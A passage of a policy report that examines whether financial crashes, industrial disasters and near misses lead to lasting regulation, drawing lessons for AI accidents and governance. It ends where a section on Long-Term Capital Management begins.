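In September 2026 a House committee unanimously approved six reform bills on subjects including hearings, independent technical review and NRC staffing. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that such reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. The AEC lost much of the public's confidence in the early 1970s, partly because it had hurried to settle doubts about emergency cooling so that they would not delay new licences. No commercial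 reactor had by then released a dangerous amount of radiation in an accident.

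## Finance: what three centuries of crashes show about new regulation

Economists date banking crises without regard to the laws that followed, so researchers can compare how often laws pass after a crisis with how often they pass at other times. This makes finance a better test of whether disasters lead to regulation than a list of famous safety laws, which cannot show how many of those laws would have passed without a disaster.

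The best-known American financial laws all seem to follow the usual pattern of regulation after a crisis. A banking panic in October 1907 led Congress to set up a commission on banking and, in 1913, to create the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The stock market crashed in October 1929, but the main reforms came only after Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the following July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose merits scholars still dispute. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set out how to wind down failing financial firms, raised capital requirements and created a consumer agency, according to Quartz.

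| Measure | Already in place | Trigger | Lag to signature | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Federal supervision of national banks | Panic of 1907 | 6 years 2 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Banking Act, 1933 | Federal Reserve and bank supervision | Crash of 1929 and later bank failures | 3 years 7 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Securities laws, 1933 and 1934 | State laws only | Crash of 1929 | 3 years 7 months and 4 years 7 months | Created the regime |
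| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Federal securities law | Enron, 2001 | 8 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Banking and securities law | Lehman Brothers, 2008 | 22 months | Strengthened an existing regime |

### Why a crash makes rules possible

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the law professor Stuart Banner surveyed three hundred years of English and American stock markets and concluded that new rules mostly come from crashes. He found that new technology had little effect on regulation. Traders quickly adopted express stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone, but no burst of regulation followed any of them.

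Banner's most detailed evidence comes from eighteenth-century England. Share prices fell in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s. Parliament considered new rules in the early 1720s, 1733–34, 1746, 1756, 1771 and 1773, which matches every fall except that of 1758–62. Prices were falling in only about a third of the years between 1720 and 1773, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. In the United States, New York passed the first significant securities law in 1792, after a crash that year, and the federal laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929. Banner calls this a general trend and accepts that some crashes led to no new rules and that rules were sometimes made without a crash.

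In his explanation, the public has always suspected speculators of manipulating prices, influencing politicians and producing nothing useful, so a crash does not reveal a new problem. While prices rise, restrictions on trading have too little support because so many people are making money. When prices fall, much of the opposition disappears. In Kingdon's terms, a crash changes the politics stream at least as much as the problem stream. A mine explosion weakens opposition less, because the owners of other mines still profit from weak rules afterward.

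### Testing the "iron law"

The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with a law that increases regulation, and calls this the iron law of financial regulation. Politicians who want to be re-elected have to act while the public is frightened, before anyone understands what went wrong. The law is then hard to repeal, because the American system makes any legislation difficult and because firms that have paid to comply have less reason to fight it. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation acts as "a bit of a moat around our business". His remark fits Stigler's theory that regulation often benefits the firms it regulates.

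Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the idea on 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She took them from a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) list and kept only those specifically about banking, which excluded Sarbanes-Oxley. Economists identify three American banking crises in the period: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91), in which more than 2,000 institutions failed, and the global financial crisis (2007–10). Romano counted ten of the laws as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a crisis or within two years of its end.

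Romano's first test was a runs test, which checks whether events are scattered at random through a sequence. The crisis-driven laws were far from random, with a z-statistic of −4.06, which would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The other laws showed no pattern (z = 0.65). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Romano sorted the laws by date, so the ones she called crisis-driven had to cluster in three short periods whatever had caused them.

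Her second test avoids this problem by pooling all 25 laws. It is a logit model, which estimates the chance that Congress passes at least one law in a given year:

P(law) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × crisis)),

where "crisis" is 1 in a crisis period, including the two years afterwards, and 0 otherwise. She estimated b₁ at 1.35, with a 1.3 percent probability of a result at least this strong if crises made no difference. Since e^1.35 is about 3.9, the odds of a law were 3.9 times as high in crisis periods. The same figure follows from counting the years in her list of laws.

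| | Years | Years with a law | Years without | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis periods | 21 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Other years | 63 | 12 | 51 | 15 |

Congress passed a law in 48 percent of crisis years and 19 percent of other years, which is 2.5 times as often. The odds were 10 to 11 in crisis years and 12 to 51 in other years. The first ratio is 3.9 times the second, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Congress passed twice as many laws per year in crisis periods, one every two years or so compared with one every four years otherwise.

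Even so, 15 of the 25 laws came outside the crisis periods. The other ten came during the 21 crisis years, but at the ordinary rate Congress would have passed five laws in that time anyway, so the crises can account for only about five of the 25.

Romano also reports that all three crises led to legislation, but three cases are few, and the periods were long. Even if crises had no effect and each year had the ordinary 19 percent chance of a law, all three periods would contain at least one law about 39 percent of the time.

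The result also depends heavily on the savings and loan crisis, which produced six of the ten crisis-driven laws. Congress passed a law in only four of the remaining 11 crisis years. Without the savings and loan years, the odds ratio falls to about 2.4, which could easily be due to chance.

### What crisis laws contain

The stronger part of Romano's study concerns content. She counted restrictive words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". She also measured complexity by counting conditional words such as "if", "except" and "unless", because each one adds a case the reader has to work out.

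| Average per law | Crisis-driven | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |
| Growth in restrictive words in banking regulations over the next year | 17 percent | 3 percent |

All three differences are statistically significant. But a word count doesn't measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone enforces it. One short sentence can ban an entire business. Romano also acknowledges that some of her results on later regulations lose their significance when she measures growth differently, and that she cannot explain why. The finding about the laws themselves does not have this weakness.

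Romano found no significant difference in how much Congress delegated to expert agencies when it understood a crisis poorly, although one might expect it to delegate more. A later abstract, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that crisis laws often reach a vote without a hearing and under rules that limit amendments, so legislators have fewer chances to catch mistakes.

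The savings and loan crisis was the exception, with restrictive words in banking regulations growing by only 2.4 percent a year during and after it, compared with 12 percent for the Great Depression and 11 percent for the global financial crisis. More institutions failed than in 2007–10, and resolving them cost the government more. But the failures were concentrated in a few regions, no stock market crash accompanied them, and different parties controlled Congress and the presidency for most of the period. Romano considers each of these as an explanation for the slower growth in regulation and finds none entirely satisfactory.

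Regulation can also grow quickly without a crisis or much legislation. Congress passed only one important banking law from 1961 to 1976, but agencies used powers they already had, and the number of restrictive words in banking rules grew by about 10 percent a year.

Other scholars reject the iron law as a general account. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections, a huge bank merger and a pandemic also led to legislation. In *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge ranked laws by importance and found that the crisis pattern is strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. Romano thinks their list of banking laws is unsuitable for testing her claim, but even on her own list, most of the laws came in ordinary times. These criticisms don't refute the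 weaker claim that a crisis makes a law more likely and much more restrictive.

### Scandals and rules in 26 countries

*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), the largest study of the pattern, covers corporate scandals such as accounting fraud but not general financial crises. It uses newspapers, legal records and earlier research to identify 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. Most of the regulations concerned financial reporting and investor protection.

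They then used a Granger test to check whether past values of one series help to forecast another. For each country and year, they estimated whether a new regulation was more likely after scandals in the previous three years, controlling for regulations in those same years. They repeated the test in the other direction, and also controlled for economic development, inflation and financial crises. A positive result means that one kind of event tends to precede the other, but does not prove that it causes the other.

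Scandals predicted regulation. In separate tests of the 26 countries, the relationship was statistically significant in 14. It was stronger in emerging markets and in countries with a weak rule of law, and absent in countries with a French legal tradition. It also appeared only between 1946 and the early 1970s. After 1970 the sample averaged 33 scandals a year, more than one per country, and when scandals are that frequent, it is hard to tell from this kind of test which one a new rule followed.

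The more surprising result is that regulation also predicted later scandals, significantly so in 15 countries. If new rules prevented misconduct, scandals should have become rarer. Hail has written that the results "cast doubt on the effectiveness of regulatory action", but there are several possible explanations:

- Managers move their misconduct into areas that the new rule does not cover.
- Explicit rules let regulators identify and prosecute conduct that was already going on, so more of it becomes public.
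- Governments pass rules and then fail to enforce them.
- Industry shapes the rules so that they do not stop the conduct that profits it.
- The rules have harmful side effects. Germany required companies to report assets at current values in 1861, for example, and reversed the requirement after it contributed to a bubble and crash in the early 1870s.

The second explanation would mean that regulation was working, and the others would mean that it was not. The study cannot distinguish between them because it counts public scandals and does not measure hidden misconduct. Chemical regulators face a similar problem, since requiring companies to report accidents can raise the number on record.

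Partial regulation may also be riskier than either very little or a great deal. In *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021) studied 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the chance of a financial crisis rises as regulation goes from loose to moderate, then falls as it becomes strict. A country with loose rules could therefore increase its risk of a crisis by tightening them only a little. The study is about financial crises and may not apply to accounting fraud.

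### How booms loosen the rules

If a crash removes opposition to regulation, a boom should restore it. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines ten famous booms and crashes since 1720 and finds that governments generally loosened rules or supervision while prices rose, then tightened them after the crash. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits this pattern least well because, although Sweden had deregulated beforehand, there is little evidence that its government encouraged risky lending or weakened supervision.

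In the earliest case, the law came before the crash. In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, which had taken over much of the British national debt, rose more than fourfold in under six months. The company worried that newer ventures were competing for investors' money, so it pressed Parliament for a law against forming joint-stock companies without permission. Parliament, many of whose members had taken bribes or shares, passed the Bubble Act in June. The market collapsed that autumn. Under this report's classification the act is closest to rules coming first, but its purpose was to keep the company's share price up. The act also contradicts Banner's claim that all English securities regulation of the century followed falling prices, unless a law on forming companies does not count as securities regulation.

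After the crash, public hostility to finance kept the act in force for a century. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, near the height of the next boom, when many members sat on the boards of new companies. A panic followed within months, and by the end of 1826 nearly 10 percent of English banks had failed. Parliament's first response included deregulation. It ended the Bank of England's monopoly on joint-stock banking outside the London area, because banks with more shareholders could raise more capital and better survive a run. This response does not fit the iron law, which Romano proposed for the United States.

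Americans loosened their rules in a similar way before 1929. Congress let national banks lend against city property in 1916 and extended the maximum term of such loans to five years in 1927, while federal supervision weakened. The law barred banks from trading in securities, so they set up affiliates to do so. The number of these affiliates grew from 10 in 1922 to 114 in 1931, and federal authorities did not restrict them until the Depression.

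Dagher chose booms that ended in crashes, so his cases cannot show how often a government loosens its rules without a crash. Khawar's index of bank regulation, built from historical newspaper articles, offers a partial check. Adding the index to credit growth improves predictions of banking crises, mostly because the index picks up deregulation five to ten years before a crisis. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) suggest a motive in *Regulatory Cycles*, a later paper with the same main title as Dagher's. In their model, competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters how able they are.

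The cycle continued after Dodd-Frank. By early 2018 the stock market was booming, and the Senate had voted to relax the rules for small and mid-sized banks, as ProMarket reported. The bill became law that May. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from it, failed in 2023.

### How far finance resembles other industries

Financial crises, much like air crashes, are focusing events, and both lead to reforms that industry then tries to weaken. But the two differ in ways that affect how well people can learn from them.

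Much of the damage from a financial crisis can be undone. Labonte (2022) writes in *Financial Regulation*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the US government pledged trillions of dollars to stabilise markets in 2007–09 and 2020 and generally got its money back. Families who lost jobs or homes did not recover so easily, but a society can survive repeated banking crises. Finance therefore suits Wildavsky's trial and error. Yet after comparing ten crises over two thousand years, Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that people have still not learned how to avoid them.

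One reason is that the cause of a financial crisis is harder to establish than the cause of a plane crash. Air crash investigators can recover a flight recorder and trace a fault to one sensor, while economists still argue about what caused the Great Depression. In 2009 Congress set up a commission to find out what had caused the financial crisis, but it passed Dodd-Frank six months before the commission reported.

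Financial firms also change their behaviour in response to rules, as American banks did with their securities affiliates. Mine owners and airlines sometimes look for loopholes too, but the physical hazards they face do not change when a regulator tightens a standard. AI developers could do what the banks did, for example by designing models to fall just below a legal threshold for computing power.

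The last difference is who benefits from the risk. During a boom, millions of investors and homeowners gain from loose rules and see the gains in their own accounts. Airline passengers may pay slightly less for a ticket if maintenance standards fall, but few would campaign for lower standards.

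## Catastrophes that brought no lasting reform

Reform after a disaster can fail in three ways. A legislature may pass no law, as happened after the Upper Big Branch mine explosion. It may pass a law that officials do not enforce or carry out. Or a regulator may adopt a rule that a later government weakens or withdraws. All three have happened since 2010, after an oil well blowout, a fertiliser explosion, a train derailment, several bank failures and the COVID-19 pandemic.

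### Attention, legislation and learning

A government can pay attention to a disaster and pass a law about it without learning from it. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland found this pattern in American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes.

He measured attention by counting New York Times stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 376 stories about hurricanes, 363 (97 percent) were about an actual storm, while 135 of 345 stories about earthquakes (39 percent) were about an actual earthquake. The newspaper published very little about hurricanes between storms, when people have time to prepare.

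For legislation, he looked at mitigation, which means reducing a disaster's damage through measures such as building codes and limits on construction in floodplains. A 1988 law let the federal government spend an amount on mitigation equal to 10 percent of what it gave states for repairs after a disaster. Congress raised the share to 15 percent in 1993 and 20 percent in 2000. But until 2000 a community had to suffer a disaster before it could get the money, and many projects had little to do with the plans states had to write. From 1988 to mid-1996, this spending was less than 2 percent of what went to general disaster relief.

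Birkland concluded that officials had not changed their behaviour, because politicians gain more from quick, generous relief than from preventing damage. Residents also lose interest once rebuilding starts, which leaves prevention to specialists. In 2001 the Bush administration ended Project Impact, a programme that helped communities prepare for disasters. Its supporters cited the light damage from an earthquake in Seattle that year as a sign that it worked, but Birkland accepts that the programme was too new for firm evidence.

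*Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* describes five common responses to disaster and counts only one as learning, a thorough investigation followed by changes based on its findings. NASA did this after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. More often, governments act before they investigate, investigate superficially, ignore the findings when they write new rules, or investigate well and then do nothing. The United States acted before investigating when it created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it created the commission on the September 11 attacks.

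A new law can undo what was learned from earlier disasters. After the September 11 attacks, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, although emergency services had responded reasonably well to the attacks. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the resulting focus on terrorism significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and the next year Congress gave FEMA back the preparedness work it had lost. Birkland acknowledges that Katrina might have overwhelmed the older FEMA too.

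### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The disaster killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and spilled 5 million barrels of oil, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023).

HuffPost reported that the House passed a safety bill that year, but the Senate did not take it up. A presidential commission then recommended making the industry pay for its own oversight and substantially raising the $75 million limit on liability for a spill. In 2012 its former members gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012).

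Two senators blamed the deadlock on colleagues who refused to debate giving coastal states a share of drilling revenue. NRDC's *Offshore-Drilling Safety Gets an F* explains that opponents of a higher liability limit argued it could drive smaller companies out of business. Neither dispute was about whether drilling was dangerous. Congress agreed more easily on compensation, and in 2012 it directed 80 percent of the spill's Clean Water Act penalties to the Gulf region. By 2025 coastal restoration had also stalled, according to Brook's *15 years after Deepwater Horizon oil spill*.

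The Interior Department could act without Congress. In 2010 and 2011 it split up the agency that had leased drilling sites, regulated safety and collected revenue, giving each job to a separate office. In April 2016 it issued stricter rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The first Trump administration loosened these rules in 2019, after reports that the safety bureau had granted 1,700 waivers. The Biden administration revised them again in 2023, and a further revision has been pending since February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

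These reversals have been smaller than they may appear. The 2019 version left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, according to the proposal in the Federal Register (2026). The proposal would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and reduce paperwork. The government estimates that it would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year.

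The reorganisation suffered a larger reversal on July 10, 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order putting leasing and safety back under one bureau. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed a key reform. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* defends the merger partly by saying that the blowout's root causes were mainly companies' operational failures. But the National Academies report that the independent studies also focused on failures of regulation. The order does keep revenue collection separate, which was another part of the reform.

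### Chemical rules after West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August, and the EPA published stronger accident-prevention rules in January 2017, a week before he left office.

The first Trump administration cut many of the new requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded them in 2024. In February 2026 the EPA proposed what Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls "a near-complete reversal". Among other changes, the proposal would alter the provisions on studying safer technologies, according to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The comment period had closed by August, and lawyers expected a final rule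 later in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

A dispute over the cause of the fire helped the rules' opponents. In 2016 federal investigators said someone had started it deliberately, and industry groups cited this when they asked the EPA to reconsider the rules. But the storage was dangerous however the fire started, because the ammonium nitrate was kept in a wooden building near homes.

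The EPA says its proposal would remove duplicate requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* says the proposal closely follows the industry's "wish list". The group campaigned for the 2024 rule, so it is not a neutral source. It reports that EPA officials repeatedly asked its representatives to prove that the agency should keep the rule.

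After more than a decade of federal rulemaking, even the 2024 version did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, to the list of covered chemicals.

The offshore and chemical rules changed with each administration because the agencies issued them under powers they already had. Agencies can use such powers when Congress is deadlocked, but they can also reverse the resulting rules if they give reasons and consider public comments, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. Both agencies also took years to finish their rules, so companies had barely begun to follow them when the next administration took office.

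### A derailment and three bank failures

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later, crews released and burned vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. Nobody died in the derailment, but about 2,000 people had to leave their homes.

The residents had unusually strong political support. Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced a bill to require two-person crews, set standards for trackside detectors that find overheated wheel bearings, and raise fines. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 in May 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it.

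Railways opposed the crew requirement, and some Republicans wanted to wait for the accident investigation. In June 2024 investigators blamed an overheated bearing and concluded that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary. By then the derailment was 16 months old and an election was approaching. Brown lost his seat and Vance was elected vice president that November, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Even without the law, Norfolk Southern had agreed to pay $600 million to settle claims by residents and businesses.

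Silicon Valley Bank failed five weeks after the derailment, followed by Signature Bank and First Republic. The government protected all deposits at the first two, and JPMorgan Chase took over those at First Republic. These steps helped stop the panic, but they also left few depositors with losses to protest about.

In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent overall. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The measure was already pending, since much of it carried out a 2017 international agreement, but the bank failures made it broader and more urgent.

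Banks campaigned against the proposed capital rule and threatened to sue. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, outlined a weaker version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent. It would have spared banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, about the size of Silicon Valley Bank, from most of the changes. Those banks would still have had to count unrealised losses on their investments, the kind of losses that had brought Silicon Valley Bank down. Regulators did not issue the weaker version before the government changed, and in November 2025 their successors loosened a separate capital rule for the largest banks.

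### COVID-19

Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the true number is much higher. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency.

The agreement is meant to get vaccines and medicines to poorer countries, and to have countries share samples of dangerous pathogens in return for some of the resulting products. Negotiators left the details of that exchange to an annex. Governments can sign the agreement only after they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. It gives the WHO no direct enforcement power. The United States did not join and left the WHO in January 2026.

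Governments adopted a less ambitious reform in 2024. They amended the International Health Regulations, which already required countries to report outbreaks, and added a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

In the United States, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the second Trump administration left it without staff in 2025. The office still existed in law, so it would appear as a reform in a list of statutes. Congress left a proposal for an independent commission on the pandemic out of the legislation. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public in under a year.

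Disagreement about the origin of the virus made reform harder. An animal origin would call for controlling the wildlife trade and monitoring animal disease, while a laboratory escape would call for stricter laboratory safety. A cautious government could do both, but because of the dispute, proposing either remedy came to imply a claim about who was to blame.

Many people also came to see the emergency response, which included closing schools and businesses, as a harm in itself. A mine explosion does not leave a comparable group of people who feel harmed by the rescue. By late 2021, more than half of American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials.

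### Whether larger harm makes reform more likely

The table covers the main measures proposed or adopted after these disasters.

| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore agency split, 2011 (US) | One agency for leasing, safety and revenue | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: 11 | 17 months | Strengthened an existing regime; partly reversed in 2026 |
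| Well control rule, 2016 (US) | Drilling regulations | Deepwater Horizon | 6 years to publication | Strengthened an existing regime; most of it survives |
| Chemical accident rule, 2017 (US) | EPA risk management rule | West, 2013: 15 | 3 years 9 months to publication | Strengthened an existing regime; cut, restored and reopened |
| Railway Safety Act (US) | Federal rail safety law | East Palestine, 2023: none | None | No reform |
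| Bank capital proposal, 2023 (US) | International agreement awaiting adoption | Bank failures, 2023: none | None | Pending measure, weakened and not adopted |
| Health regulation amendments, 2024 | International Health Regulations | COVID-19: about 7 million reported | 5 years 8 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | International Health Regulations | COVID-19 | More than 5 years to adoption | Would strengthen an existing regime |

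Larger death tolls did not reliably bring faster or stronger rules. SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed fewer than 800 people when it spread in 2003, and governments agreed on a major revision of the International Health Regulations two years later. They had been discussing a revision since 1995, so SARS sped up a change that was already under consideration. In coal mining, too, the fastest law followed the Sago disaster, which was far less deadly than Monongah.

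The amount of harm may still matter, because these comparisons include only cases that drew enough attention to reach a legislature, and most small accidents never do. Among the cases here, the cause of the harm, the strength of the opposition and the cost of the remedy seem to matter more than the number of deaths. COVID-19 lacked two of the conditions proposed for AI warning shots, a clear cause and political agreement.

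This affects the Pareto model of AI accidents, which assumed that any accident above a certain size would force reform. Suppose instead that each survivable accident of that size leads to effective reform with probability p, and that q is the chance that such an accident is irrecoverable. The chance that an irrecoverable accident comes before reform is then

q ÷ (q + (1 − q)p).

The result is q, or about 0.8 percent at an exponent of 0.3, if reform always follows an accident, and it rises to about 3 percent if reform follows only one accident in four. These figures are illustrations, but they show why a society that relies on learning from disasters needs to know how often disasters bring no reform.

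### What a count of statutes misses

Acts of Congress changed almost nothing about offshore safety after the 2010 spill. In 2013 the commission's former members gave Congress a D+ but judged drilling safer than before the spill, according to Efstathiou in *Panel Report Card*.

The National Academies list many changes that needed no new statute. Regulators required companies to adopt safety management systems. The industry spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap leaking wells and updated more than 250 safety standards. Companies responsible for more than 90 percent of production now take part in a voluntary programme to share data on incidents, including near misses.

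Similar changes followed East Palestine. Within weeks, railways promised about 1,000 more trackside detectors, and in April 2024 the federal rail regulator required most trains to have at least two crew members, one of the stalled bill's main aims. The explosion at West led to a 2015 law on storing ammonium nitrate, the chemical involved, but only in Texas.

It is harder to tell how much safer these changes have made people. The National Academies committee judged that offshore companies had improved considerably but were still only approaching the middle of its five-level scale for risk management. The committee relied on its members' judgement because there was too little data to calculate the trend in risk. Some companies still do not take part in the voluntary programmes, and the industry has made no visible collective commitment to a safety culture.

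Voluntary change also leaves gaps in regulators' authority. Contractors do at least 80 percent of offshore work, but American regulators can enforce the safety management rules only against the companies that hold the leases, which must make sure their contractors work safely. North Sea authorities can regulate contractors directly.

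## Reform without mass deaths: near misses, non-fatal accidents and exposés

The number of deaths does not determine how strong a reform will be, so lawmakers might act before anyone has died. An accident can frighten people without killing anyone, and a near miss can show how a disaster would happen while doing little harm. An exposé, meaning published reporting or research that causes a scandal by revealing a hidden, continuing harm, can lead to a law without any accident. People who expect small AI accidents to bring rules in time are relying on events like these.

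### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. According to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, the flame ignited a polyurethane seal, and the fire spread along the cables into a reactor building.

Those cables served both the safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems and most of another's. The water above the first reactor's core fell from its normal 201 inches to 43, leaving about an hour before it would have boiled down to the core, according to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*. Operators restored the water supply in time, and nobody died.

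Regulators already knew that fire was a danger. Since February 1971 they had required companies to design plants to minimise fires and to use noncombustible materials "wherever practical". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, inspectors had recorded a concern about a year before the fire that the cable installations at Browns Ferry fell short of "good industry practices", but nobody corrected them. The fire showed that one cause could defeat several layers of protection that engineers had treated as separate.

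The NRC appointed a review group, and *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine et al., 1976) set out its lessons eleven months later. Guidance followed that May, and binding rules took effect in February 1981. The rules responded directly to what had gone wrong. Plants had to keep duplicate safety cables and equipment at least 20 feet apart, or protect them with barriers and fire-fighting systems, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

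However, the binding rules took almost six years, and Three Mile Island happened in that time, so the fire may not have been their only cause. Compliance was also slow. The campaign group NIRS cites a 2007 NRC letter as evidence of significant violations of the fire rules at Browns Ferry itself.

### The Santa Barbara oil spill

On January 28, 1969, a well that Union Oil was drilling more than five miles off Santa Barbara, California, blew out. Workers sealed the well, but oil kept escaping through faults in the seabed. By December about 100,000 barrels had leaked, according to *Santa Barbara Well blowout; Santa Barbara, California*, a record kept by NOAA, the federal ocean agency. The spill killed no people, but NOAA's *45 Years after the Santa Barbara Oil Spill* gives a count of nearly 3,700 dead birds.

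Local residents had warned of pollution for years. *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill and Its Effect* (Spezio, 2018) describes how the Johnson administration hurried to sell drilling leases because it needed money for the Vietnam War and social programmes. Officials in Santa Barbara asked for a moratorium, then for a buffer zone and more time. An assistant secretary at the Interior Department told them any leak would be contained at the well. His assistant wrote in a memo that the department "preferred to not stir the natives up any more than possible".

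Work on the main law that followed, the National Environmental Policy Act, began in 1966, when Senator Henry Jackson and his staff started on a bill to make federal agencies consider the environmental effects of their projects. At first they did not know about the Santa Barbara leases. The effort stalled in 1968 because few of Jackson's colleagues thought it urgent, and Interior Secretary Stewart Udall testified that no such policy was needed.

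Three weeks after the blowout, Jackson introduced a new bill. People across the country had seen the blackened beaches on colour television. Udall, by then out of office, compared his own decision on the leases to the Bay of Pigs. President Nixon had handled the spill badly and expected to face Jackson or another environmentalist senator at the next election, so he backed the bill. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 372 to 15, and Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970, eleven months after the blowout.

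The size of the spill does not explain this result. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 35 million gallons off Cornwall, about eight times as much. The American government responded with a plan for coordinating clean-ups, but Jackson's bill made no progress the following year. The smaller spill reached American beaches, and Spezio shows that Jackson could blame it on the kind of decision his bill was meant to change.

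The act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and let the public comment. It would have given Santa Barbara's residents a hearing, but it did not make a well less likely to blow out. In April 1969 the government lifted a temporary ban on drilling, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Commemorating a Major Environmental Disaster*. No nationwide ban followed, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Oil Spill Kicked Off Anti-Pollution Era*. A separate law of April 1970 made polluters pay to clean up oil.

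Later in 1970 Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency and Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act. The spill's influence on these is harder to establish. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who thought air pollution near their homes was serious rose from 28 to 69 percent, and an oil spill cannot account for much of that increase.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to war. Communication was dangerously slow. American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a second message with tougher terms arrived before they had answered the first.

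The following June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link that began working on August 30, 1963. It was cheap, it fixed a problem both sides had just experienced, and it did not require either side to give up weapons.

The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect in October 1963, almost a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators had discussed a test ban since 1958, largely because of public alarm about fallout, and the United States and Britain had proposed a ban with nearly the same limits two months before the crisis. The near miss therefore helped bring about a measure that was already pending. The treaty cut fallout, which was not what had made the crisis dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground and building more weapons.

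The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to Krueger's argument that politicians will act on AI when their own lives are at risk. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need anyone to interpret the near miss for them. But their fear led to agreement only on measures that required little sacrifice, and they did not know how close they had come to nuclear war. An account of a Soviet submarine commander who considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships became widely known only in 2002.

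### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

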